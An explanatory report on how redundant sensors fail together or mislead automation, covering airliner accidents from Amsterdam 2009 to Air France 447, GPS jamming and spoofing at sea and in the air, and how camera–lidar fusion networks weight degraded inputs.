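Several accidents with disagreeing sensors involve the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Lift grows with this angle up to a limit. Beyond that limit the wing *stalls*, meaning the airflow breaks away and lift drops sharply. Small vanes on the sides of the nose measure the angle by turning with the airflow.

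| Flight | False reading | Correct reading available? | What the aircraft's systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines 1951 (2009) | One of two radio altimeters | Yes | Cut thrust on the false reading |
| Lion Air 610 (2018), Ethiopian 302 (2019) | One of two angle-of-attack vanes | Yes | Pushed the nose down on the false reading |
| XL Airways Germany 888T (2008) | Two of three angle-of-attack vanes | Yes | Followed the two that agreed |
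| Qantas 72 (2008) | One of three air-data units | Yes | Filtered out most false values but acted on some |
| Air France 447 (2009) | Airspeed probes that iced up together | None that the computers could identify | Handed control to the pilots |
| West Air Sweden 294 (2016) | One of two main attitude displays | Yes | Showed both, then removed the warning that they differed |

### One altimeter closed the throttles

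On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing radio echoes from the ground. The right one was correct, but the left one showed −8 feet and had been giving false readings since shortly after take-off. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally used the left altimeter and switched to the right one only if the left reported an error. The left altimeter had labelled −8 feet as valid, so the autothrottle kept using it.

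The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare", which reduces thrust to idle in the last moments of a landing. The mode requires a radio height below 27 feet and flaps extended beyond 12.5 degrees, and it can't start while the aircraft is holding a selected altitude. The false reading met the height condition, and the crew had set the flaps to 15. When they stopped holding 2,000 feet and selected a rate of descent, the autothrottle reduced thrust to idle.

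The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, so it correctly continued to follow the descent path to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to maintain lift. Two automatic systems on the aircraft were using heights that differed by about 2,000 feet.

The conflict was visible in the cockpit, where the captain's display showed −8 feet and the first officer's showed the correct height. A warning about the landing gear had sounded several times, and a third pilot, who was observing, remarked that a radio altimeter had failed. But the pilots' manuals did not cover the autothrottle's dependence on the left altimeter, and the only direct sign of the wrong mode was the word RETARD on their displays. Idle thrust also looked normal because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the descent path, and it had to lose both height and speed.

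The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet, the control columns shook to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back. The crew applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet up, too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

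The Dutch Safety Board concluded that several circumstances combined to cause the accident. The altimeter gave false readings, and the aircraft approached the glide path from above. The crew had not completed their preparations by 1,000 feet and should have abandoned the landing then. They also did not monitor the speed, and they carried out the stall recovery badly. The investigators never found a single cause for the false readings.

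They also criticised Boeing, which in 2004 had reviewed two incidents in which the same mode had started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet and concluded that this was not a safety problem because pilots had enough warnings to step in. An incident at Sydney six weeks after the crash gives that view some support. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Avionics system event* (2010) describes another 737-800 whose left altimeter produced false data. The thrust levers moved towards idle, but the pilot corrected them immediately and the aircraft landed safely. Most crews would probably notice the problem, but the Amsterdam crew were busy with a late checklist and a training flight, and they had an innocent explanation for the falling speed.

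Two other points in the Dutch report apply to redundant systems generally. Boeing argued that pilots needed no special procedure for an altimeter failure in flight because the second altimeter would take over, but that happens only if the aircraft recognises the failure. The investigators also suggested calculating this kind of risk over the approach rather than the whole flight. If the approach takes 5 minutes of a two-hour flight, averaging over the whole flight makes the hourly risk look 24 times smaller.

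From 2006, new 737s had a partial remedy in software that allowed the mode to start only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use it because they had another manufacturer's autothrottle. Tests after the accident showed that this comparison did not always prevent the mode from starting wrongly.

The US regulator, the FAA, required changes to the aircraft in stages. One rule, listed by the US Department of Transportation, dealt with flight control computer software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2014) then ordered airlines to replace the older autothrottle computers, so that a single undetected altimeter error could no longer cut the thrust. It covered 497 aircraft registered in the United States and gave their operators 36 months to comply, which put the deadline more than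 eight years after the crash.

### One vane pushed the nose down

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX. When the angle of attack became high with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the pilots countered MCAS with their trim switches, it stopped, waited five seconds and acted again if the reading was still high.

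On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The error was a constant bias, and the individual readings were not absurd. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, covers both the vane's repair history and the design of MCAS in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The same fault had affected the previous flight, after mechanics fitted the vane. That crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but KNKT found that their log entry was incomplete and that nobody repaired the fault. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

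A false vane reading affects more than MCAS, because the aircraft also uses the angle to correct its speed and altitude readings and to warn of a stall. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists the possible effects of a falsely high reading from one vane: repeated nose-down trim, a shaking control column on one side, and warnings that the two sides' readings of speed, altitude or angle of attack differ. A crew could therefore face a stall warning and several other alerts at once, none of which identified MCAS.

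The AOA DISAGREE alert, which warns of conflicting angle-of-attack readings, did not work on many of these aircraft, including Lion Air's. Boeing had meant it to be standard, but the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. A working alert would have shown pilots that the vanes disagreed, but not which vane was faulty or that a function they had never heard of was using it.

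KNKT also examined Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, criticised these assumptions in 2019. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the tail movement alone, without the other alarms that a faulty vane would set off.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack vane jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right vane showed about 15. An airliner cannot climb away from a runway at an angle of attack of 75 degrees, so a check on the left vane alone could have rejected this value, but MCAS acted on it. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail enough by hand. They switched the electric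 trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators agree that MCAS acted on false data but disagree about why the data was false and whether the probable cause should include the crew's actions. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives the probable cause in Ethiopia's final report as repeated MCAS inputs triggered by a false angle of attack. According to AVweb's *NTSB Announces Detailed Criticism Of Ethiopia's Max 8 Accident Findings*, the Ethiopian investigators blamed the vane's failure on electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's production. The NTSB says that the vane broke off when it hit an object, most likely a bird, and that the Ethiopian report left out the NTSB's evidence. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* adds that the NTSB also wanted the probable cause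 to include the crew's handling of trim and thrust.

Whether a bird or a wiring fault disabled the vane matters more for maintenance and liability than for the design of MCAS, since either could disable one vane and the other vane was working.

Boeing made three changes to MCAS. It now acts only if both vanes agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and has a limited effect that the pilot can override with the control column. Two readings are not enough to identify the faulty vane, so the new software leaves MCAS off when they disagree. That is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. If both vanes are wrong in the same way, the limits on MCAS's effect still help.

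### Two frozen vanes outvoted a working one

An Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack vanes, enough for a majority vote. On 27 November 2008, an A320 of XL Airways Germany was making an end-of-lease check flight near Perpignan. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), which summarises the findings of the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that technicians had rinsed the aircraft before the flight without protecting the vanes. Water entered two of them and froze at altitude. According to *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008), vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed fixed until the end of the flight.

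The two vanes had frozen at nearly the same angle, one typical of level cruise, so in cruise all three vanes agreed and there was no conflict to detect. When the aircraft slowed down and the true angle rose, only the third vane followed it. The flight control computers accepted the two unchanging values and rejected the third.

In its normal mode the A320 limits the angle of attack, so a pilot who pulls the stick fully back should not be able to stall it. The crew decided to check this protection at about 4,000 feet, which left little height for a recovery. They slowed the aircraft and waited for the protection to activate, but the computers were using an angle-of-attack reading that never changed. The stall warning sounded because it could still respond to the third vane. The crew applied full thrust, which raised the nose steeply. The automatic trim had already moved the tail far in the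 nose-up direction, and the trim stopped working when the computers dropped into a more basic mode. The crew did not trim by hand, lost control and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

The BEA put most of the blame on the improvised check. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew did not know about the frozen vanes and lacked training for check flights. A written procedure would have given them a minimum speed at which to stop slowing down, whether or not the protection had worked. Airspeed would then have served as an independent check on the angle of attack.

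Voting on the A320 family failed again in 2014, with the opposite result. Two vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze during a climb. The angle at which they froze was harmless then, but would have meant an approaching stall at the higher speed and altitude the aircraft reached later. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew switched off the affected units and regained normal control. European regulators issued an emergency procedure, and Airbus later tightened the software's monitoring of the vanes.

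### Spikes that passed the filter

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began to send brief false values on every quantity. These units supply speed, altitude and angle of attack to the other systems, and the other two were working correctly. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, as FlightGlobal reports. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

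The computers did check for false values. They calculated the angle of attack in this way:

1. They took the average of vanes 1 and 2, and used the middle of all three values as a reference.
2. If vane 1 or vane 2 moved too far from the middle value, they stopped using the average and held the last good angle for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted longer than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
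4. If it did not, they returned to the average once the 1.2 seconds were over.

A single short spike did no harm, because it ended before the computers returned to using the average. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, it entered the average unchecked. Suppose the true angle of attack is 2 degrees and the spike is 50. The average of the two readings is then 26 degrees, while the middle value of all three sensors is still 2. Because 26 degrees is far above the stall angle, the computers push the nose down.

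The faulty unit did not mark its data as invalid. The ATSB reported during the investigation that the other two units worked correctly throughout. Airbus developed the software in the early 1990s, and its safety assessment did not fully cover the case of a unit producing frequent spikes.

The failure depended on unusual timing. Investigators knew of three occasions when units of this type had produced such spikes, and only this one led to a pitch-down. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB as saying that it was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Ordinary flight testing would almost certainly have missed it. Engineers might have found it by simulating faults, if they had thought of repeated spikes and varied the interval between them.

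Airbus redesigned the algorithm to cope with the spikes. It could do this without knowing what had triggered them, which the ATSB never found out.

Faults can also arise inside the flight control computer, after the readings reach it. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus said the following month that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in one version of the flight control computer, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to replace or modify it before affected aircraft flew again. Comparing sensors would not reveal such a fault, because the sensors may all be correct.

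### Three probes iced up together

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The computers subtract the pressure of the still air around the aircraft. At low speeds, the difference *q* is about ½ρ*v*², where ρ is the density of the air and *v* the speed, so *v* = √(2*q*/ρ). If ice in the tube reduces *q* to a quarter, the calculated speed falls by half. (At cruising speed the formula is more complicated, but a blocked tube still gives too low a speed.)

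The A330 has three of these probes. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 flew through ice crystals at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's finding that ice had probably blocked the probes and made the measured speeds temporarily inconsistent. Because this common-cause failure affected several probes at once, the middle value was no longer a safe choice, and the computers had no reliable speed to use.

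The flight computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to a reduced mode called alternate law, which does not prevent a stall. The designers had intended this response for such a case, and relied on the pilots to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until the airspeed readings returned. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. According to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, it was fully stalled less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

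The speed on the left display was invalid for 29 seconds at first, so it was valid again before the stall developed. But the computers stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. This rule makes sense on the ground, where there is too little wind to turn the vanes that measure the angle. But in the stall, the aircraft was falling with its nose up, and the air met it from below at more than 40 degrees. Little of that air entered the forward-facing speed probes, so the measured speed dropped below 60 knots and the computers discarded the angle-of-attack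 readings that showed the stall.

The rule also reversed the meaning of the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, as recovery from the stall required, more air entered the probes, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning restarted. When he raised the nose again, it stopped. It is uncertain whether this misled him. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither pilot mentioned the warning, even when it sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

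The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists the main steps that led to the accident: inconsistent airspeed readings, control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, the crew's failure to connect the lost readings with the right procedure, and their late recognition that they had left the intended flight path. Aviation specialists still argue about how much weight to give the crew's handling. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable. But this crew had to take control at night and in turbulence, with a few seconds to work out what had failed and no display of the angle of attack.

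Airbus and Air France already knew that this model of probe was prone to icing, and the airline had begun replacing it two days before the accident. EASA had studied earlier cases and decided not to make replacement mandatory. After the accident, it required probes from a different manufacturer in at least two of the three positions. The third could still be an improved probe from the original manufacturer, and an aircraft carrying both designs had some protection against a weakness peculiar to either one. Both designs are heated tubes facing into the same air, so severe enough icing could still block all three.

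### Two displays, one of them false

On 8 January 2016 a Bombardier CRJ200 operated by West Air Sweden was carrying mail from Oslo to Tromsø at night. Each pilot had a display with an artificial horizon, which shows whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level. Each display took its data from a separate inertial unit. The captain's unit failed, and his display showed the nose rising fast while the aircraft was flying level. The Swedish accident investigation authority's *Final report RL 2016:11e* (SHK, 2016) found that the co-pilot's display was working and matched a third, standby horizon. Two of the three sources were therefore correct, but no computer voted among them, so the pilots would have had to identify the faulty one themselves.

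The autopilot disconnected, and the captain pushed the nose down in response to the false display. The night was too dark for him to check the display against the view outside. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots did not immediately communicate about the problem, so the captain did not learn that his colleague's display differed from his. The aircraft exceeded its maximum speed after 17 seconds, according to the Aviation Safety Network, and the pilots then talked mostly about which way to turn, which they disagreed on. The aircraft hit the ground 80 seconds after it began to lose height, killing both pilots.

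The aircraft's displays showed a warning message when their pitch or roll readings differed. But whenever a display showed an extreme attitude, it also removed less important symbols, including this message, so that the pilot could concentrate on recovering. False data made the captain's display show an extreme attitude, so the message that could have revealed the fault soon disappeared. The simulator in which the crew had trained kept the message on the screen.

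AeroInside's *West Atlantic Sweden CRJ2 near Akkajaure on Jan 8th 2016* (2016) quotes SHK as attributing the accident to "insufficient operational prerequisites for the management of a failure in a redundant system". SHK recommended standard calls for the first moments of an emergency, so that pilots would tell each other what they see. It also asked regulators to ensure that displays keep important warnings on the screen in extreme attitudes. The displays would have had to keep this message visible from the start, because the captain reacted within seconds.

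### Rules that investigators could read

All seven aircraft used rules that engineers had designed, and none used a trained network to combine its readings, which made the failures easier to explain. When the Dutch Safety Board had all eight certified versions of the 737's autothrottle and flight control software tested with false altimeter values, the versions responded differently. On Air France 447, the 60-knot rule explained why the warning had stopped. Engineers can also use such an explanation to find a repair, such as adding a condition that the second sensor must meet.

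A trained network has no 60-knot rule to find and edit, so investigators would have to experiment to learn which features of the readings had caused a mistake. Retraining might correct the network's response to those readings but change its response to others. The accidents therefore give reason to trust designed rules mainly after a failure, when someone knows what to look for. The A330's rule for handling spikes was readable, yet it went unquestioned for well over a decade before it failed.

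Other findings would apply to any software. Water froze and locked two vanes at the same angle, and ice crystals blocked several probes at once. A trained network would have received the same false readings. It might have done better by giving more weight to other signals, such as engine thrust and nose angle, but only if its training had included cases in which the duplicate sensors were wrong together.

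## What happens to ships and aircraft when satellite position is lost or false?

Ships and aircraft get much of their position data from satellites, mainly those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS). The signals are faint when they arrive, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. *Jamming* blocks them with radio noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate a position. *Spoofing* replaces them with counterfeit signals that cause the receiver to calculate a false position.

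A jammed receiver normally reports that it has no position, so the crew know they need another source. Spoofing is a silent fault because the receiver gets strong signals that are consistent with each other and gives a plausible position with no error message. A receiver's integrity check can miss a consistent set of counterfeit signals, and a gate can miss a false position that moves away from the true one slowly enough.

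The US Army apparently considers jamming less dangerous to civil aircraft than spoofing. The University of Texas Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) cites Todd Humphreys, a researcher at the lab who has taken part in tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. He says that some tests in the region involve spoofing, and that the Army placed powerful jammers along the edge of the range to drown out the counterfeit signals. Nearby pilots lose GPS as a result, but they can tell that it is gone.

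### How a false position spreads

A receiver calculates its own clock error along with its position. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a spoofer delays every signal by one microsecond, every measured distance comes out 300 metres too long. An error in the receiver's clock would have the same effect, so the calculated position stays the same and the calculated time is wrong by a microsecond. To change the position, the spoofer has to delay the signals by different amounts. A spoofer can therefore falsify the position, the time or both, and a false time spreads to any equipment that sets its clock by the receiver.

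A false satellite position also affects other equipment that uses it. A terrain warning system that looks up ground height on a stored map will look in the wrong place, so it may sound over a plain or stay silent in front of a hill. Aircraft also broadcast their satellite position to controllers and other aircraft through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). If a controller relies on that broadcast alone, the controller and the pilot will see the same false position, so neither can correct the other.

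False satellite positions can also corrupt the estimate from an inertial unit, which senses motion without any radio signal. Its errors build up, and many systems use satellite positions to correct them. Suppose an aircraft is flying straight while a spoofer makes its satellite position curve away to the right, accelerating at 0.017 metres per second squared. The accelerometers measure no such acceleration. An error of a tenth of a degree in the estimated tilt would account for the difference, so the estimator may wrongly adjust its tilt estimate by that amount. After a minute, the satellite position is 31 metres off and the inertial estimate has followed it. If the false signal then stops and no genuine one replaces it, the wrong tilt keeps the inertial estimate curving to the right. After another minute it is about 120 metres off.

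A real estimator would spread the discrepancy over several quantities, and one with accurate gyroscopes would change its tilt estimate less. Some of the error would still remain after the false signal ended. A pilot who compared the satellite and inertial positions during the spoofing would find that they agreed, but only because the satellite position had been used to correct the inertial one.

### A loose cable and a 17-mile error

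On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles farther east, in the shipping lanes to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Interference played no part in this accident. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to the cable of the ship's GPS antenna. Its connection came apart about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda on 9 June, perhaps because someone had tripped over it. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning from the ship's heading and speed. This ignored the wind and sea, which pushed the ship west-south-west for the rest of the voyage. By the times in the ship's records, the fault lasted about 33 and a half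 hours. (The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours fits the whole voyage from the pier.)

The receiver did report the loss. It chirped for one second, showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen, and marked the positions it was sending as invalid. It could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The autopilot kept steering by these positions because its software did not read the marking, so it missed the fault that the receiver had reported. The autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank positions or stop sending. Raytheon had designed its receiver to keep sending positions under the same label that it used for satellite positions. The NTSB (1997) wrote that the receiver should have identified itself as a combined instrument and indicated its mode. The industry's data standard made this difficult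 because its list of modes did not include dead reckoning.

The autopilot also had an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But once the receiver lost the satellites, it also used dead reckoning, with the same gyrocompass and speed log, so the two positions stayed almost the same however far the ship drifted. The ship drifted 17 miles in 33 and a half hours, an average of half a knot. At that rate, the difference from an independent position of similar precision would have passed 200 metres in about 13 minutes.

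Several other sources on the bridge looked like separate evidence:

| Source | Where its information came from | Could it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| GPS screen | Dead reckoning from gyrocompass and speed log | Only through the letters SOL and DR |
| Autopilot's own calculation | The same gyrocompass and speed log | No |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | Officers copied them from the GPS screen | No |
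| Map drawn over the radar picture | GPS output | Only if an officer compared it with the radar echoes |
| Loran-C receiver | Radio stations on land | Yes |
| Echo sounder | Depth of water under the ship | Yes, near the shoals |
| Radar | Echoes from land and buoys | Yes, near the coast |
| Lookouts | Lights and the colour of the water | Yes, near the coast |

The Loran-C receiver showed the correct position where the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The officers expected it to agree with GPS to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the US coast. At the average rate of drift, the two positions would have been more than a mile apart after about two hours.

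The chief officer testified that he compared the ship's GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that the Loran-C position was about a mile south-east of the GPS position. This is hard to reconcile with the drift, which had probably carried the ship about 14 miles west-south-west by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately checking one system against the other.

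A coincidence then seemed to confirm the false position. The chief officer was expecting the buoy that marked the entrance to the shipping lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time, bearing and distance. The target was probably a buoy marking a wreck, about 15 miles from the one he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye.

The second officer, who took the next watch, did not see the second buoy in the lanes, but he told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He took no action when lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water ahead. He had set his radar to a 6-mile range, but a 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket. The crew normally set the depth alarm to sound with less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but had left it at the harbour setting of 0. The NTSB estimated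 that the usual setting might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers had some reason to rely on the autopilot's alarm. Poor reception had made the GPS position jump about on earlier voyages, and the alarm had usually sounded when it did. They probably took silence to mean that GPS was working. This time the receiver switched to dead reckoning, and its position changed steadily instead of jumping. The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act, as well as the company's training and the design of the bridge system.

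### Jamming over New Mexico

On 14 May 2026, a Beech C90 air ambulance crashed in New Mexico after its crew had reported losing GPS. It was flying at night from Roswell to Ruidoso to collect a patient, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. It hit the Capitan Mountains, and both pilots and two flight nurses died. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

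| Time | Jamming and recorded ADS-B data | Aircraft and controller |
|---|---|---|
| 23:52 | | Takes off from Roswell |
| 23:58:39 | Interval between data points lengthens from 2–3 seconds to about a minute | |
| 00:00:26 | | Controller says the aircraft is 1,000 feet too high; pilot reports losing GPS and asks for a heading |
| 00:01:17 | Controller asks a supervisor to have the jamming stopped | |
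| About 00:05 | Supervisor contacts the military | |
| 00:07:34 | Data return to 2–3 second intervals | |
| 00:08:30 | | Crew report "a visual on Ruidoso"; controller then clears them for a visual approach |
| About 00:10 | Supervisor tells the military that it can resume | Aircraft begins to descend |
| 00:10:27 | Interval lengthens again to about a minute | |
| 00:14:45 | | Aircraft starts to climb from about 9,400 feet |
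| 00:15:26 | | Last recorded position, at 9,823 feet; it hits the mountain about 250 feet farther on |

The ADS-B data suggest that the request to stop jamming took about six minutes to have an effect. Reception then seems to have been normal for about three minutes and poor again for the last five. These data are indirect evidence of what the pilots' instruments showed. The NTSB has not said whether their GPS came back, or whether they were using it after accepting the visual approach. A separate tracking device on board recorded GPS positions for the whole flight, so the jamming evidently did not affect every receiver in the same way.

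The crew's flight briefing included a notice that GPS and ADS-B might be unavailable within 240 nautical miles of the test site at 10,000 feet, during hours that covered the flight. Even so, after reporting the loss, the pilot asked for a satellite-based approach to the airport before asking for the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft with radio beams from the ground.

That substitute may not have been available. The charts prohibit both approaches when the crew cannot get a local altimeter setting, the air pressure value entered to make an altimeter read correctly. The airport's automated weather service was out of order, and the preliminary findings do not establish whether the crew could have obtained a setting another way. If they could not, a fault unrelated to GPS had removed the main ground-based alternative to it.

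A visual approach needs neither system, but it makes the pilots responsible for avoiding terrain. The sky was clear at Roswell, 46 nautical miles from the crash, and there was no moon. The Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet, lay between the aircraft and the airport. In an Associated Press story carried by WTOP, retired airline pilot John Cox argues that losing GPS should not cause a crash and that "there's got to be more to it than that".

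The NTSB's preliminary findings establish that the military was jamming GPS and that the pilots reported losing it. The NTSB has not yet assigned a cause, and its final report is not due until 2027. The Radionavigation Lab goes further than these findings when it writes that the NTSB has for the first time held GPS jamming to be a factor in an accident. The Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says only that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation.

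### Counting interference

Figures for how often interference happens are hard to interpret. *GNSS Interference*, by the training company FlightSafety, cites an FAA average of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025 but does not define a report. Several crews may report the same transmitter, some may mistake jamming for spoofing, and crews who never notice a false position will not report it. The figure therefore does not show how many transmitters or flights were involved, although it does suggest that spoofing is no longer rare.

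It is also hard to establish who is responsible. Estonia and Finland blame Russia for jamming in their region, which Moscow denies, according to *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links*. In the United States, the military and the FAA routinely carry out planned jamming and spoofing tests, according to the Interagency bulletin.

*Aviation Cybersecurity*, a September 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as threats but had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. According to the GAO, suitable monitoring tools exist, but the FAA does not have them, so it can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. Relying on reports works better for jamming than for spoofing, because a crew has to notice that a position is false before they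 can report it.

The FAA had also not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems that the GAO reviewed, according to *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026). The GAO found that some of the systems that carry text messages between controllers and pilots have inadequate authentication and encryption, so an attacker could send a crew a forged message cancelling their clearance. A crew who suspected a false position could not safely treat a text message as independent confirmation. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of the GAO's recommendations for the FAA, which include continuous monitoring for interference.

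### Countermeasures and their gaps

No single alternative replaces satellite navigation everywhere. Each of the following covers some of its tasks:

| Countermeasure | What it provides | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial navigation | Position without any outside signal | Errors grow with time, and earlier spoofing may already have corrupted the estimate |
| Ground-based radio aids | A position or approach path independent of satellites | They work only within range, and an approach may also require other equipment |
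| Radar, depth readings and lookouts | A check against charts and visible landmarks | They offer little in the open ocean, and someone has to make the comparison |
| Signal authentication | Proof that a signal came from a genuine source | It cannot restore a jammed signal |
| Other satellites | A second source of position | A jammer that covers their frequencies can block them too |
| Sun, moon and stars | A position that radio interference cannot affect | Cloud can hide them |

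An inertial estimate is a better check on satellite data if the satellite data have never corrected it. A designer can keep two estimates, one corrected for accuracy and one left uncorrected for comparison. The uncorrected one soon drifts, and with a tilt error of a tenth of a degree, it would be about 3 kilometres off after ten minutes. It could still expose a sudden jump of 50 kilometres, but not a spoofed drift that grew no faster than its own error. More accurate inertial units would expose slower drifts, but they cost more.

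Ground-based aids help only if pilots are ready to use them. During the New Mexico flight, three other aircraft reported losing GPS, and one of their crews had difficulty identifying a ground-based aid and needed extra help from the controller. Giving such help takes up the controller's attention when several aircraft need it. In March 2026 the FAA issued an updated interference guide that includes recommended responses for pilots, according to Carey's *FAA Releases Updated GPS Interference Guide*.

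Authentication is the most direct defense against spoofing, but it can only show that a satellite produced the signal, not that the signal reached the receiver by a direct path. If an attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay, the authentication codes are still correct but the timing is wrong. The receiver therefore also needs to check for unexpected delays, which requires a trustworthy clock.

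Armed forces have a more secure GPS signal called M-code, but they have struggled to install receivers for it. The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* describes an October 2026 GAO report, which found that some US military aircraft and ground vehicles may not have fully modernized navigation until the 2040s. The GAO also expects some bombs and missiles to get M-code before the aircraft that carry them. A weapon usually receives its starting position from the aircraft, so this mismatch could cause synchronization problems before and after launch.

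Sensors already on board can sometimes reveal a false position. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot received positions from both GPS and Loran-C, but it used only the one the crew had selected and never compared the two. Software that raised an alarm when they differed by more than a mile could have alerted the crew on the first afternoon. The two positions alone would not have shown which was wrong. In deep water, the officers would have had to check the GPS screen, but near the shoals they could have used the echo sounder, because the water under the ship was far shallower than in the shipping lanes.

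## What do trained networks do when one of their sensors degrades?

A network that fuses camera images with lidar points usually has no engineer-written rule for conflicting readings, such as an alarm that sounds when two positions differ by more than a mile. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how it responds to a dark image or a sensor misaligned by a bent bracket. They degrade one input, run the network and count its mistakes.

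### From two sensors to one map

Most of the networks in these experiments detect objects in four steps:

1. **Encode.** Two separate networks, called encoders, turn the images and the lidar points into *features*, lists of numbers that describe what is at each place.
2. **Project.** The software moves both sets of features onto one top-down map of the surroundings, called a bird's-eye view. Lidar points already have coordinates. Camera features don't, so the network has to estimate a distance for each part of the image, and a wrong estimate puts a car's features in the wrong cell of the map.
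3. **Fuse.** The network combines the two sets of features in each cell.
4. **Detect.** Further layers read the combined map and output a box for each object, with its class, size, direction and speed.

The third step has two common forms. One, *concatenation*, puts the camera's numbers and the lidar's numbers side by side, and the next layer takes weighted sums of them across neighbouring cells. BEVFusion, a widely used design, works this way and uses the same weights day and night.

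*Attention* computes new weights for every scene. For each cell of the lidar map, the network scores the relevance of nearby camera features, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted average of those features. This is more flexible, but the scores measure relevance, which is different from reliability. Because the weights always add up to 1, a cell whose camera features all come from black pixels still receives those features at full weight. Neither form includes anything like the Kalman filter's gate unless the designer adds it.

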